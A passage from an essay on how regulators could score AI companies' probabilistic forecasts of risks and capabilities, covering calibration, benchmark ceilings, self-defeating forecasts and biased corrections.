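A record like this would have made Anthropic's April 2026 risk report easier to judge. The year's security incidents did not strictly disprove its rating of "very low", but if the report had stated a probability that a model would escape from a test environment, that forecast could have been scored. The European code already calls for estimated dates from its signatories, so regulators would mainly need to add probabilities, an outside judge and publication.

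Someone outside the company should also choose some of the questions, since a company could build an excellent record by predicting easy things. Even then, one year's record would reveal only large faults. With 20 unrelated questions, a well-calibrated company would expect two outcomes below its low estimates and would get five or more about 4% of the time. AI questions are usually related, so a few bad results in the same year would be weaker evidence than this calculation implies.

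### Why AI forecasts are hard to correct

Reference class forecasting needs comparable cases, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. Engineers have the same difficulty with fusion power stations, which nobody has yet built. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a proposal to use other projects of similar novelty and complexity. AI companies could similarly use their own missed deadlines. For catastrophes, they could count near-misses, but someone would still have to judge how likely a near-miss is to become a disaster.

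Benchmarks cause a different problem because most have a maximum score. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath left almost no room for a later model to beat expectations. If a company's high estimate is 100%, no result can exceed it, so the company's record will contain some results below the forecast range and none above it. A reader could easily mistake this for optimistic forecasting. Measures without a maximum, such as task length or revenue, avoid the problem, though measuring task length requires evaluators to keep finding longer tasks.

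A forecast can also prompt action that changes the outcome. If a company gives a 40% chance of a security breach and then fixes the weakness, the breach may not occur, and the company will then get a worse Brier score than one that said 5%, did nothing and also avoided a breach. The company could instead forecast what would happen without new safeguards, but nobody could score that forecast once the company had added them. A better solution is to record the probabilities from before and after the fix and score only the second. Readers can then see the original warning, and acting on it doesn't worsen the company's score.

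The greatest danger is correcting in the wrong direction. Outside forecasters have often predicted too little AI progress, so a regulator could make this mistake by marking down every AI company's capability forecast, even though the evidence from oil fields and toll roads might seem to justify it. For the five tests in AI Digest's survey, the results for 2025 averaged about 1.10 times the median forecasts, so the method that lowered the developer's 100 units to 80 would raise the next set of test forecasts by 10%. For AI companies' revenue, the ratio was 1.9. One year is a very small reference class, and the respondents did not work for a single company with something to sell. Still, marking capability forecasts down without evidence could hide a downside scenario for the public, in which dangerous abilities arrive before the safeguards do.

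Test scores have tended to be higher than forecast, while people have tended to adopt technologies, including driverless cars and AI-written code, more slowly than predicted. A regulator should keep separate records for the two kinds of forecast, because a correction based on their average error could make both worse.
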